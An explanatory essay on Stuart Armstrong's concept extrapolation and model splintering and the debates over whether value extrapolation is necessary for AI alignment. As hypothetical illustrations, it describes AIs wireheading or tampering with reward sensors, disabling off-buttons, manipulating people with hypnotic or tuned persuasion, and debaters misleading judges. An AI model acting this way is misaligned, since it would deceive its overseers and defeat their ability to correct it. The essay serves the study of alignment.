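# Concept extrapolation: Stuart Armstrong and Aligned AI's thesis that alignment depends on extending human values to new situations

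## Model splintering: how a goal loses its meaning when the world-model changes

Concept extrapolation means taking a concept or goal that makes sense in familiar situations and extending it acceptably to ones where the old definition breaks down. It matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because an AI learns its goals from a limited set of examples and then acts outside them. Suppose a household robot learns to give people whatever they ask for, and every person in its training data is an adult. Then a three-year-old asks it for the bright pills on the top shelf. "Do what people ask" and "do what is good for people" now conflict, but they always led to the same actions in training, so the training data can't settle which one was the goal.

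The vocabulary for such cases comes from Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman. A *feature* is a property that a model uses to describe the world, such as colour, temperature or "human". *Model splintering* happens when a change of world-model leaves old features or concepts ambiguous or undefined. When it leaves a goal or a reward function (the rule that scores an AI's results) ambiguous, they call this *value splintering* or *reward splintering*. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept acceptably across a model splintering, and *value extrapolation* does the same for the concepts on which values, goals or rewards rest. The robot's two possible goals are *candidate extrapolations* because they fit the training data equally well but disagree in a new situation. The child is *out of distribution*, meaning outside the range of situations that the training data covered.

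Concepts break in this way because most labels stand for a bundle of features that usually occur together. When those features stop occurring together, the label no longer refers to one thing. Armstrong places small and large breaks on one continuum. In 2022 he told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, that a car in a new colour lies at one end and a complete change in one's picture of reality at the other. The repainted car is obviously still a car, but other concepts split into more than one. The old notion of temperature, as in "it feels hot today", became one concept in physics and another in the study of how people feel heat.

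Armstrong introduced model splintering in a long post in 2020, when he was a senior researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Gorman, who worked with him on AI safety, would ask how alignment research would get into real AI systems. He would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build it in, and she would ask about everybody else. Gorman later explained that their company, Aligned AI, was the answer to that question. It launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation, according to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*. In the discussion under the founding announcement, *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, Armstrong gave two reasons for choosing this problem. It seemed central to alignment, so one error would not make all the work useless, and the research had already produced some key concepts. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, he stated the company's belief that solving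 value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment.

Several readers of the announcement took the idea for Eliezer Yudkowsky's older "coherent extrapolated volition". Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the person, by working out what people would want if they knew more and had more self-control. Armstrong replied that he extrapolates features from one model to another, and that this can begin before the AI knows anything about human psychology.

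### Models, refinements and rewards

Armstrong wanted a definition broad enough for physics, moral codes and machine learning. He started from something all models share, which is that knowing some facts lets you infer others. A model, in the 2020 post, has three parts:

M = {F, E, Q}

F is the set of features. For gas in a closed room, these might be pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas. A feature may have several values at once, or none. White light, for example, has many frequencies and no height. E is the set of environments in which the model holds, where each environment is a combination of feature values. For Newtonian mechanics, E excludes environments with speeds close to that of light. Q is a probability distribution used to make predictions. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the environment is in the set E₁, given that it is in the set E₂. Armstrong deliberately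 left out any set of "true worlds" underlying the features, since no agent has special access to one.

A refinement is a new model, M∗ = {F∗, E∗, Q∗}, that covers every environment M covered and is at least as good by some chosen standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q takes environments of the new model to environments of the old one, and it must reach every old environment. E∗₀ is the set of new environments that q can translate. One compares the models by checking Q(E₁ | E₂) against its counterpart in the new model, Q∗(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)), where q⁻¹ gives all the new environments that correspond to an old one.

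The ideal gas law, for instance, treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation adds a feature that differs from gas to gas, the volume that a mole of the gas's molecules takes up. The old environment, "one litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure", splits into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. The map q sends all of these back to the old environment by dropping the new feature. Predictions improve, and the extra distinctions do no harm, because nobody had a goal that depended on the old description.

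Now add a goal. Let R be a reward function on the old features. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R∗ on the new features that gives the same score wherever the two models overlap:

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) for every e∗ in E∗₀

The equation does not constrain R∗ on environments outside E∗₀, and there may be many of these. Armstrong's definition of reward splintering follows from this lack of constraint. A refinement splinters R when R has several "natural" refactorings that differ by more than a tolerable amount somewhere in E∗.

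### Bleggs and rubes

In an example Armstrong borrows from Yudkowsky, an AI sorts two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and do not glow in the dark. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. The human supervisor labels the training objects by colour alone, but the AI also detects shape, texture and glow. An object gets a 1 for each of four properties it has (red, smooth, cube-shaped, non-glowing) and a 0 for each it lacks.

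The supervisor has in mind "count red objects". But the AI could equally well learn this:

cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red

An ordinary rube scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, and a blegg scores 0, exactly as under the supervisor's rule. Any four weights that add up to 1 do the same, so infinitely many reward functions fit the training data. In this one, redness counts *against* an object, and the training data give no sign of it. The rules part company only over objects that mix the two kinds:

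| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |

New features alone do not cause splintering. If the AI learns to tell red from reddish purple, but every reddish-purple object is still a smooth dark cube, all the refactorings still agree. Poor light does not cause splintering either, because an AI that can see only an object's colour can use Q to infer that a red object is probably a smooth dark cube, and the odd-looking formula still gives it 1. Splintering happens when the correlations fail. Suppose the AI discovers that the objects contain metal. Every rube in training contained palladium, but many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium. The reward now splinters over a property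 that neither the human nor the AI was tracking in training, and the AI can detect this by comparing its new model with the training environment.

The comparison has to go back to training, because a series of small changes to the model can hide an ambiguity in the reward. Suppose the AI models only colour, moves into a world where colour and shape vary independently, and carries "count red objects" across without difficulty. When it later adds shape to its model, the extension again looks obvious. But comparing the training data directly with the full model shows that the original reward might have been about red things or about cubes.

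### Why study the step between two imperfect models

Much theoretical work on AI starts from an ideal and then approximates it. The best-known ideal is AIXI, a hypothetical agent that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what it observes. Armstrong thinks starting from an ideal directs attention to the wrong place. If AIXI lived through the change from classical to quantum physics, it would shift probability from some programs to others, as it does with every observation. Its calculations would not distinguish this shift, which puts its goals in doubt, from any other. One can always redescribe the change afterwards as ordinary updating on evidence, but only after finding the missing feature, which is the hard part, and adding it.

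His other argument is that nobody has a complete moral system in a form an AI could use, so there is no ideal to approximate. People do have partial rules and some sense of what counts as a reasonable extension of them. Armstrong imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour, a concept that has since splintered into reputation, integrity, chastity, vengeance and more. Telling Homer to use modern concepts instead would not help, because those will splinter too. Armstrong expects this to happen to happiness. The useful question is how Homer could have asked the AI to extend his concept. Extending a concept also has the practical advantage of requiring less than defining it fully. If workers remove the odd objects before they reach a sorting machine, the machine needs only a way to handle the ambiguities that slip through, not a general theory of rubes.

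Armstrong wants an AI to treat splintering as a signal to seek human feedback and act cautiously. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so the AI should ask for it when its reward has several natural refactorings that imply different behavior. Designers have proposed cautious AIs such as "quantilizers", which choose at random from among their better options instead of always taking the top one. Armstrong objects that the settings of these AIs don't determine *when* to be careful. Under his scheme, an AI becomes conservative when its reward splinters, and very conservative when it splinters badly.

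Asking humans for more feedback will fix cases where they have a clear preference that the AI has missed, but not cases where they have no settled preference to report. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong describes people as having their own "training distribution", the range of real and imagined situations over which they hold firm or vague preferences. His example of going beyond it is an AI chief executive that avoids the obvious cheats, such as hacking the stock ticker, and then tries something far weirder. In 2022 Armstrong told Filan that asking the human is a stopgap for current systems, and that a bigger difficulty is getting the right extrapolation onto the list of candidates at all.

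### Problems with the definition

The weak point is the word "natural", and Armstrong himself gave an example of how much depends on it. If one more ordinary rube is added to a world with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, "count red objects" is a refactoring of the original reward, but so is "count red objects except that one". Both match the training data. Without some restriction, every reward splinters whenever anything changes, even if only a few more seconds have passed. Philosophers know this puzzle from Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which covers things that are green if someone first examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every green emerald found so far is equally evidence that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue.

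Armstrong's remedy is to allow only refactorings that can be stated simply in the new features, and to ignore small disagreements. He did not define a measure of simplicity or a threshold for "small", and he acknowledged that these terms were vague. Simplicity also depends on the choice of features, since a rule that is short in terms of temperature may be long in terms of "difference from the standard temperature". So somebody must choose the features and the measure before using the formalism to detect splintering, and that choice can involve a lot of human judgement about what matters.

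Sometimes an unnatural rule is correct. A commenter on the 2020 post imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting machine should leave those two alone, but the simplicity test would reject a rule like "every rube except that one." An AI can state the correct goal simply only if it has a feature for "on display."

Filan raised the grue problem with the example of someone who has always wanted a high bank balance. The Bitcoin blockchain gets longer almost every day, so almost every day presents a new situation, and "high until the chain reaches a certain length, low after that" fits all the evidence to date. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly, but replied that the set of *acceptable* extrapolations stays small, and that one should ignore a sudden reversal unless something hints at it, as people do when they reason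 about the physical world. Asked how to program this, he suggested penalizing complexity, though he did not want to rely on that much, and using people's preferences about their own preferences, since hardly anyone wants their values to flip for no reason. His answer helps somewhat by making the problem look no worse than ordinary induction, but it leaves "natural" undefined.

Another commenter on the 2020 post objected that leaving the training distribution and changing one's own model are separate events. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs will learn to go by colour. If it is then shown a white cat, it is out of distribution, but its features and probabilities are the same as before. Leaving the distribution is something that happens to a system, so preventing it calls for watching the environment. The system changes its model itself, so preventing that calls for changing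 how it learns. Armstrong asked why the distinction was important, since insights about one case might carry over to the other, and said he was mostly interested in what an agent could do for itself once it suspected it was out of distribution. The commenter accepted that the remedies at that stage might be much the same.

The formalism can describe the white cat, since a refinement may keep the features and only enlarge E. But the person doing the analysis makes that enlargement, and the classifier may have no representation of E to enlarge, which limits the alarm. The commenter also noted that in most neural networks the set of features never formally changes, and recommended defining rewards only over features that survive any refinement, such as sensor readings. This prevents splintering in the formal sense, but the reward can still lose its meaning. In an example from Armstrong and Gorman,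 an AI gets its reward from detectors that measure a gas in the atmosphere. If it tampers with the detectors, the readings are still well defined but no longer measure the gas.

A reader of the same post by Armstrong and Gorman wondered whether splintering was just "underspecification", the machine-learning term for a training process that could return many different predictors of about equal accuracy. The two are hard to distinguish in a system with fixed features, and the table of bleggs and rubes could illustrate either. Armstrong adds the case where the features themselves change and the goal has to be restated in new ones.

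### From the formalism to value generalisation

Armstrong went on to rebuild the scheme in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. *Generalised models* collects his posts on this work. In his slides for a talk, *“Generalised” models*, he noted that the mathematics handled changes of environment well, but handled features poorly and left out improvements to Q. This made transitions between models hard to understand, and transitions were the reason for the project. He told Filan in 2022 that the formalism "may be too general" and that he did not know whether it was useful except as a thinking tool. It is easy to construct toy examples in it where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, so it gives little indication of which to expect in practice. Because of the formalism, he was confident that any change of world-model, however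 strange, could be written in a common form, but he thought the remaining questions had to be settled by experiment.

He returned to the subject in August 2026 under a new name, value generalisation. *Value generalisation theory of change* starts from the claim that goals refer to features of a model, not to the physical reality underneath. Those features depend on what the agent is trying to do. A wandering doctor may divide rocks into pretty and boring, or in the way and not in the way, while a geologist needs a far richer set of features. The goal "save lives" uses the features "save" and "lives", and it needs new features when the model changes.

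Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, distinguishes value generalisation from *empirical generalisation*, which means updating features so that the agent can go on influencing the world effectively. An agent doing only empirical generalisation can discard features that are no longer useful. Scientists, for example, lost nothing when they refined the concept of heat and dropped vitalism, the belief in a special life force. But an agent whose goal is to avoid human suffering must keep the concept of suffering, even if a model based on atoms predicts events better, and must redefine and extend it. Unlimited data and computing power would in principle be enough for empirical generalisation, but not for value generalisation, because part of that task is a moral choice that observation alone can't settle. Armstrong therefore considers value generalisation strictly harder.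 He also expects progress on it to improve empirical generalisation, and so make AI more capable, while progress on empirical generalisation would help value generalisation little.

The rule against discarding a feature is clearer than the 2020 definition about what an acceptable refactoring must keep. It does not determine which replacement to choose, so the problem with "natural" remains. Armstrong's own example of honour also poses a problem for the rule. Some people would say that their ancestors were wrong to care about vengeance and chastity as they did, and that an AI should not preserve a place for that concern.

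## The thesis: value extrapolation as necessary and almost sufficient for alignment

"Necessary and almost sufficient" combines two claims that need different arguments. The first is that no method of making a powerful AI safe will work unless something extends human values to new situations. The second is that an AI with this skill needs little else. Armstrong's reason for the second claim is that the skill "allows AIs to draw correct conclusions from imperfectly defined human data". He placed concept extrapolation at "the very center" of AI alignment in a 2022 interview with Filan on AXRP. Most of the researchers who argued with him accepted that a safe AI has to know something about human values, but they disagreed about how much.

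### Situations nobody has judged

*Beyond the human training distribution* describes an AI chief executive whose job is to maximise its company's stock value. Its weird plan is for the company to make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, that serve as personal assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting, intending everything that follows. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company shuts down. But the shareholders now own the only such teddies in existence, which bring them prestige, listen well and run their social media accounts superbly.

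The plan splinters the idea of shareholder value, which used to mean raising the share price and now has to cover a rare possession. This is awkward, but one could try to estimate what the teddies are worth and compare that with the lost shares. It's harder to decide whether anyone should make such creatures. Most people haven't thought about it, so they would compare the creatures to something familiar, such as pets or servants, and their answer might depend on which comparison came to mind first. Armstrong calls situations like this *morally underdefined*. They are not wholly undefined, because people usually extend their values to new cases without disaster. For instance, people rarely conclude that hacking the stock ticker is moral.

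Armstrong also gives cases with much higher stakes. Imperfect copies of human brains, running on computers, might end death, but the copies might have subtly altered personalities or lose many of their memories. He asks how much extra risk of human extinction people would accept to avoid that outcome. His favourite historical case is the start of the American Civil War. The constitution seemed to rule out secession, but nobody had settled whether a president could prevent it. Lincoln and his predecessor extended the same precedents to different conclusions. His predecessor held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not stop it, while Lincoln claimed war powers and stopped it.

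### The argument for necessity

Armstrong's case comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A powerful AI will bring about situations that no human has judged.
2. The terms that people use to limit an AI, such as "safe", "low impact" and "informed consent", depend on human values, and their ordinary meanings give out in those situations.
3. So any safety method that relies on such terms will fail unless something extends them.

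Armstrong directed this thesis against a two-stage plan for alignment, in which researchers first learn how to make a powerful AI do anything at all safely and add human values afterwards. Yudkowsky proposed testing the first stage by having a superintelligent AI copy a strawberry without doing anything drastic to the world. Armstrong agreed that an AI that passed would probably be aligned, but he said nobody could build one without giving it human values.

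Even an AI with such a small task affects the world, if only by ordering supplies. Its designers want those effects to be small, but the right measure of size isn't a physical one. The AI's work might slightly unbalance the Earth, changing the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would displace trivial mass by comparison, yet nobody would want the AI to kill everyone to correct the orbits. And if the AI builds nanobots to copy the strawberry, it has to decide who may use them afterwards.

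One reader replied that people do care about large physical changes such as shifts in the weather, but leave the weather to chance because they can't control it. An AI that foresaw that running a fan would also steer a hurricane would have a harder decision than a human with the same fan. Armstrong answered that people would mostly not mind a change that preserved the general pattern, such as the same weather arriving six days late. But the objection helps his case, because the more side effects an AI can foresee, the more it has to judge.

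Another reader thought recognising a morally neutral effect might be easier than recognising an improvement, in which case a safe AI would need only the easier skill. Armstrong replied that many acts are neutral only because their good and harm offset each other, so the AI must be able to weigh the two. That is true of an AI that makes trade-offs, but one that refuses whenever it sees a serious harm doesn't need to weigh them.

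The premises are hard to deny when an AI acts freely in the world, but the conclusion doesn't specify who must extend human values to new situations. Humans could do it one case at a time if the AI stopped and asked them.

### Can the AI just ask?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, defended that option. He agreed that "dangerous" and "large" depend on human values, but thought little followed from this. He pointed out that GPT-3 already contained a great deal of knowledge about human values, possibly more than he had. He saw no need to build all human values into an AI when it could act as a well-motivated person would for an employer.

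Armstrong offered a hard case in which an AI knows that its actions will decide which of two new AI designs people deploy, and either design will lead the world into unprecedented situations. Shah said the AI should act like a good personal assistant, explaining the consequences of each design and asking people which they want. If their answer depends on the order of the questions, the AI should ask how they want such questions put to them. If that fails too, it can pick at random or take an average, and if there is no time to ask, it should make its best guess. Shah expected that most supposed disasters from an AI's ignorance of values would not come up, could be solved by deferring to a human, or would not matter much.

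Armstrong and Gorman called this potentially powerful, but thought that it depended mostly on the AI being "well-motivated". An AI that cared only about meeting a feedback requirement might fill the universe with pseudo-humans who always gave it feedback. Even a well-meaning AI has to know when to ask. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is normally a pointless question, but it is vital if there is a cat between the AI and the wall. The AI also has to infer people's values from their answers, which requires a theory of how human minds work, and Armstrong and Gorman hold that observation alone can't provide one. They argued that all of this is much easier for an AI that already knows people's extrapolated preferences, and doubted that it was possible otherwise.

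A commenter objected that a human, Alice, could do all this for Bob, or even for an alien, without knowing their extrapolated preferences, and that she would make mistakes but probably not catastrophic ones. Armstrong thought that with a sufficiently strange alien, she would only project human assumptions onto what it did and said. The commenter answered that her first job would then be to learn how the alien thinks, and to be very conservative until she had.

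Armstrong and Gorman show that an AI needs judgement about what matters to people to ask good questions, but that doesn't mean it must be able to extend human values into very strange futures before it can ask its first useful one. They agreed with Shah that an aligned AI need not know all of human values if it starts with enough structure to work out the rest as needed. They also suggested that an AI might use feedback to learn more about values, then use what it learned to ask better questions. If that works, an AI could learn much of its skill at extrapolation by asking questions.

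Asking people what they want is a weaker safeguard when others can manipulate them or when they don't know what they want. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on philosophical problems in AI safety, raised both problems with Shah. Suppose a friend sends you a letter containing philosophical arguments that an AI may have tuned to persuade you. Shah thought your own AI should warn you, make sure you understood the consequences and then respect your decision. Dai replied that unless the AI could tell good philosophy from merely persuasive philosophy, incautious people would fall for such letters and cautious people would have to stop discussing philosophy with anyone. Shah suggested that the AI could point out that the letter was one-sided, or that a different letter would have convinced you of the opposite. Dai answered that if people are that easy to persuade, it isn't safe for them to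 read their own AI's counterarguments either.

Dai also argued that uncertainty about your values makes you easier to threaten. For example, someone might threaten to torture a huge number of simulated people unless you hand over resources. If you were certain that negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, was wrong, you could refuse and use those resources to create more than enough happy people to compensate. Shah granted that full knowledge of human values would help here in a way that *intent alignment*, meaning an AI that tries to do what its user wants, would not.

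Shah still gave such problems a low priority. In estimates he called very fake, he put the chance of existential catastrophe at roughly 10% from failed intent alignment and 0.1% from AI persuasion, a ratio of about 100. Dai put the ratio between one and five. Shah also limited his original claim to failures that happen because the AI does not know what people want, which excludes many of Dai's cases. Those cases support Armstrong's premise that human answers can't settle everything. But they also make Armstrong's task harder, because an AI that extrapolates values must decide which arguments ought to change people's minds.

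### Keeping to what people already accept

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, proposed that an AI could avoid most of these questions by staying within ordinary norms. His example was an AI trying to make its supervisor a cup of tea. Whenever no option is clearly acceptable, it does nothing and leaves the decision to the supervisor. Armstrong replied that to judge which trade-offs are acceptable, the AI would need so much information about human preferences that it might as well be fully aligned.

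Byrnes answered by contrasting two instructions that Alice might give an assistant. She might ask it to help as much as possible without doing anything she would regard as catastrophic, and tell it that doing nothing is always acceptable. Or she might ask it to distil her preferences into a formula and maximise it in every situation, however bizarre. Byrnes thought the cautious instruction was basically doable, but that the ambitious one was very hard and much more likely to lead to catastrophe if the formula was slightly wrong.

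Armstrong's reply about the tea sounded to Byrnes as if it treated values as a long list, where each item takes the designers some effort. Byrnes expected an AI that watched a lot of YouTube videos to form one decent concept of conduct that is widely considered uncontroversial. The designers would then only have to motivate the AI to act within that concept. More complicated norms would require more videos, but no extra work on motivating the AI.

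In Byrnes's sketch, the AI may take an action only if the action bears less than a 1% resemblance to each of several warning patterns, such as "I'm causing destruction", "the supervisor wouldn't like this" and possibly "pushing the world into uncharted territory". If no action passes, the AI does nothing. Because such an AI might never act, Byrnes would have it gather evidence and consult its supervisor. To keep the AI from slanting its questions, he suggested that it send humans a dump of internal data to inspect, whose contents it can't control.

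Armstrong and Gorman answered that an AI can achieve ordinary results by unusual means. For example, it might make a video to persuade someone of something reasonable, but use a colour scheme that happens to hypnotise that particular viewer. A coarse description of these events would include nothing unusual. Byrnes replied that they were imagining an AI trained on human grades, which might well learn to look as if it followed norms, and that he had a different design in mind. A third commenter objected that if an AI uses any handwritten test of acceptability to generate its plans, it will find plans that pass the test but violate criteria nobody wrote down.

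The hypnotic video is a case of splintering, because "persuade" used to mean giving someone reasons and now also covers exploiting a quirk of their nervous system. Byrnes's fixed-cost argument explains how an AI could learn the ordinary concept with little effort. His AI would catch the video only if its warning patterns applied to *how* it persuades people as well as to the result. If they did, it could stop once it detected that the old concept no longer fitted. That requires a good deal less than value extrapolation, because the AI wouldn't need to know the right extension of "persuade".

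The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related case against necessity in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He hopes to control early AIs' motivations and options well enough to use their work in making the next generation safe. Under this plan, an early AI needs to behave well only in a limited range of situations, so the dispute with Armstrong is over whether anyone can keep a powerful AI within that range.

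### What "almost sufficient" leaves out

Nobody can define human values precisely for every possible future. Armstrong argues that value extrapolation is almost sufficient for alignment because the better an AI extends values, the less precise the definitions have to be. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo understands that he must throw the ring into Mount Doom, and he doesn't need to be told not to rename his house "Mount Doom" and use the fireplace. An AI that generalised at least as well could work from a short list of principles and some basic information about what people value.

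When a reader asked how anyone would know that the problem was solved, Armstrong compared it to planning a moon landing in 1968. NASA could not test the whole mission in advance, but it had solved many component problems and understood the physics. For value extrapolation, he wanted success in every case that people can fully test, such as an AI that runs a school from a list of moral principles. He also wanted a theory of what happens in extreme cases, failed attempts to break the method, and inspection of the AI's internals. The reader answered that alignment researchers wanted most of this anyway, and that the theory of extreme cases would be new but looked about as hard as understanding how machine learning generalises at all. Armstrong agreed that the list was not very novel. If success requires that theory, value extrapolation could be "almost sufficient" for alignment while nearly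 all the difficulty remains.

Commenters named several other problems that good extrapolation might not solve: combining the preferences of different people, software bugs, and *mesa-optimisation*, in which a trained system develops internal goals that differ from the ones its training rewarded. One commenter thought mesa-optimisation had nothing to do with human values in particular.

The most serious omission is that an AI might predict exactly which extension of their values people would endorse, and still pursue something else. Byrnes had made a similar point when he separated the problem of aiming an AI at a goal from the problem of choosing the goal. Armstrong addresses this in *Value generalisation theory of change*, the 2026 posts that lay out his case as lettered claims. Claim J is that "explicit value generalisation is much more useful than implicit value generalisation". The implicit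 kind is an ability somewhere inside the AI that may have no influence on what it tries to do. An explicit method takes the old features, the old goal and the evidence that the model has splintered, and produces new features and a new goal for the AI to pursue. Armstrong expects that people could then test, and to some extent prove, that the AI generalises human values at least as well as a human would. He points to existing research on giving reinforcement-learning agents uncertain goals as a way to connect the result to what the AI does.

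Claim J correctly identifies what is missing, but it states a requirement without giving a method for meeting it. It defines solving value generalisation to include control over the AI's goals, so the solution looks sufficient partly because the definition includes the hard step. Armstrong's research plan has three components: recognising that the AI has left its training distribution in a way that affects values, choosing the features to use there, and reaching a good decision and criticising it. Making a trained AI act on that decision comes later, when he would combine the components in a "prealigned" model.

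### The comparison with coherent extrapolated volition

Readers who mistook the idea for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition also asked what progress anyone had made on it in a decade. Yudkowsky's method extrapolates people, and Armstrong's extrapolates features. Armstrong also worried that idealising a real person might gradually produce somebody terrible, whose values would then become the AI's goal, though he thought Yudkowsky's latest version had less of this problem. He argued that Yudkowsky's method cannot start until someone solves *symbol grounding*, the problem of tying a symbol to the thing it represents, whereas extending concepts correctly is part of the solution.

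Armstrong's and Yudkowsky's proposals start in different places, and Armstrong's gives researchers something to try on simple systems. The proposals are more alike in morally underdefined situations, where people have no view for the AI to find. Armstrong and Gorman wanted an AI to phrase its deeper questions so that the answers would approximate those of people's "idealised selves". Someone then has to define an idealised self, and Armstrong distrusted that part of Yudkowsky's proposal.

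### The 2026 restatement: alignment as one problem

Armstrong's introduction to his 2026 series, *Value Generalisation Program*, presents value generalisation as necessary for alignment in situations that neither an AI nor a human has encountered. The central premise is now claim E, that alignment probably can't be divided into smaller, simpler problems, at least without generalisation. Armstrong spent years looking for methods that would divide it, and thinks the ones he worked on succeed only by being very limited. An AI confined to a box can safely answer only narrow questions. A low-impact AI can perform only specific tasks that people have set up in specific ways. An AI made indifferent to being switched off won't resist, but it won't help either, and it might melt down the off-button to make a coin.

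People would prefer a *corrigible* AI, one that respects the purpose of the off-button, keeps the button working, makes sure its sub-agents obey it, and helps people decide when to press it. Such an AI is close to Shah's well-motivated assistant. Armstrong treats corrigibility as another concept an AI has to extend, because no list of rules covers everything a good assistant would do to remain correctable.

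He says the same of informed, uncoerced consent. "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" puts enormous pressure on a parent, but the parent would want to hear it if it were true. The parent would not want the AI to have created the danger, or to have let it develop when it could have stepped in sooner. So a rule about consent soon needs other values to interpret it. An AI that shared only people's present values could still manipulate them in some future circumstances without breaking any of its rules, because people have no present standard for what will count as trickery in those circumstances.

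Armstrong is also wary of *scalable oversight*, in which weaker AIs, or AIs debating each other, help humans supervise a stronger one. He found several flaws in early versions, mostly by attacking the assumption that one debater's gain is always the other's loss. Others easily patched the flaws, but he became less confident in the approach because a system with no known flaws may still be unsafe. A supporter of debate could instead see the easy patches as a reason for more confidence.

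Armstrong allows that some method might work with only partial generalisation, but he says the two together would then amount to solving the full problem, most plausibly because the method let humans contribute their own ability to generalise. This makes the necessity claim hard to refute. If Shah's assistant or a debate system turned out to be safe, Armstrong could count it as a case of value generalisation. The claim would then give researchers little reason to work on generalisation directly instead of on assistants or debate.

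Many safety researchers don't expect any single method to be enough. They propose combining several imperfect protections so that one still works when another fails, a strategy called *defence in depth*. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start from the premise that every alignment technique has conditions under which it may fail, and examine whether different techniques share them. If three protections each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures have the same cause. In the second case, the second and third protections add no protection beyond the first.

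Armstrong holds that most alignment failures are failures of value generalisation. This implies something close to the bad case, because a sufficiently strange situation could then defeat every protection at once. But failures of the same kind need not happen at the same time. An AI that melts down its off-button and a debater that misleads its judge both expose a gap in somebody's concepts, and neither failure makes the other more likely. Armstrong accepts that grouping these failures together is a judgement call, and in *Value generalisation theory of change* he calls it the "true crux" of his case. He proposes to test it by attempting the project and seeing whether the framework brings quick success or the problems turn out to be unconnected. If they are unconnected, defence in depth becomes more promising, because they are less likely to defeat every protection at once.

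## Goodhart's law as a failure of extrapolation

Goodhart's law is a good test of Armstrong's claim that most alignment failures are failures to generalise values. Under this law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop doing so once the measure is optimised. People rely on such measures because their goals are often hard to measure directly. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the examples of test scores as a stand-in for education and step counts for health. A school that teaches only to the test can raise its scores while its pupils learn less.

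On Armstrong's reading, people choose a measure, or proxy, V in situations where it matches their true goal U, and a powerful optimiser then moves the world to situations where V and U differ. His example in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) is a nail factory whose AI counts straight pieces of metal. In an ordinary factory, that is nearly the same as counting nails. As the AI gains control of the world's metal production, the count of straight pieces keeps rising while the number of real nails falls. Unlike the household robot, which met a child by chance, this AI creates the unfamiliar situation itself, because V is highest there.

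A commenter on the post showed the same thing with arithmetic. Suppose U = x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so nobody has noticed that it matters, and people maximise V = x. Both quantities draw on the same resources, so x + y can't exceed 20. At x = 2, U is 22. Raising x to 10 reaches the resource limit and increases U to 30. After that, each extra unit of x reduces y by one, and at x = 20, U has fallen to 20, which is lower than at the start. V rises throughout, so people tracking only V wouldn't see that U starts to fall after x = 10. If the limit had been 12 instead of 20, any increase in x from 2 would have lowered U.

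### Wireheading and adversarial examples

Armstrong fits two other well-known failures to this pattern. In *wireheading*, an AI takes control of the channel that delivers its reward. The reward signal was only information about the goal, but it matched the goal as long as the AI couldn't touch the channel. An *adversarial example* is an input that an opponent designs to break the link between a system's features and the concept they stand for, such as a picture altered so that a classifier mislabels it.

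Wireheading is a hard case because it always fits the training data perfectly. An AI that learns from videos of happy people could conclude that its goal is to make such videos. Armstrong told Filan that an AI with a good model of the world should also find the intended goal, happy people, without much trouble. That goal fits the data slightly worse than wireheading, but far better than a goal about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He said he strongly believed this but had not proved it.

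The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect, and Armstrong's reading fits some better than others. It fits *extremal* effects, where optimisation pushes the world into a region where the old relationship fails. It also fits many *causal* effects, where someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, as in wireheading. It doesn't fit *regressional* effects, which come from noise. If a company hires the top scorer out of a thousand applicants, that person will probably be slightly less able than the score suggests, because they were probably also lucky. The test still measures what it always did, so the company needs to discount high scores rather than extend a concept.

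Poor extrapolation only partly explains *adversarial* effects. People can still apply their concept of a cat to the altered picture, so only the classifier's features fail. Better features would help, but an opponent can then look for weaknesses in those. Wireheading can also have a cause other than poor extrapolation, since an AI might know exactly what its reward was for and still pursue the signal.

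### From noticing the split to acting on it

In Armstrong's remedy, the AI first notices that features which used to occur together no longer do. It then generates candidate extrapolations of its goal. It rules some out or asks a human to choose, and if several remain, it acts conservatively across them. The AI trained on videos would notice that it can now make a video of a happy person who doesn't exist. Its candidates would include "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people".

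To rule out the second candidate, Armstrong hopes to find a formula for wireheading that barely refers to human values. A reward is usually about a large part of the world, while the device that measures it is a small part, so a formula might detect an AI that controls only the device. He gave 40% odds that a good enough formula exists.

Asking a human is easy when an image classifier can print out two pictures. A commenter on one of Armstrong's 2022 posts doubted that this would work for a very advanced AI, in which one inscrutable abstract concept might diverge from another. The AI could use its intelligence to work out how to ask the question, but only if it already wanted to know what the human wanted, so the question would no longer be an independent check on its motives.

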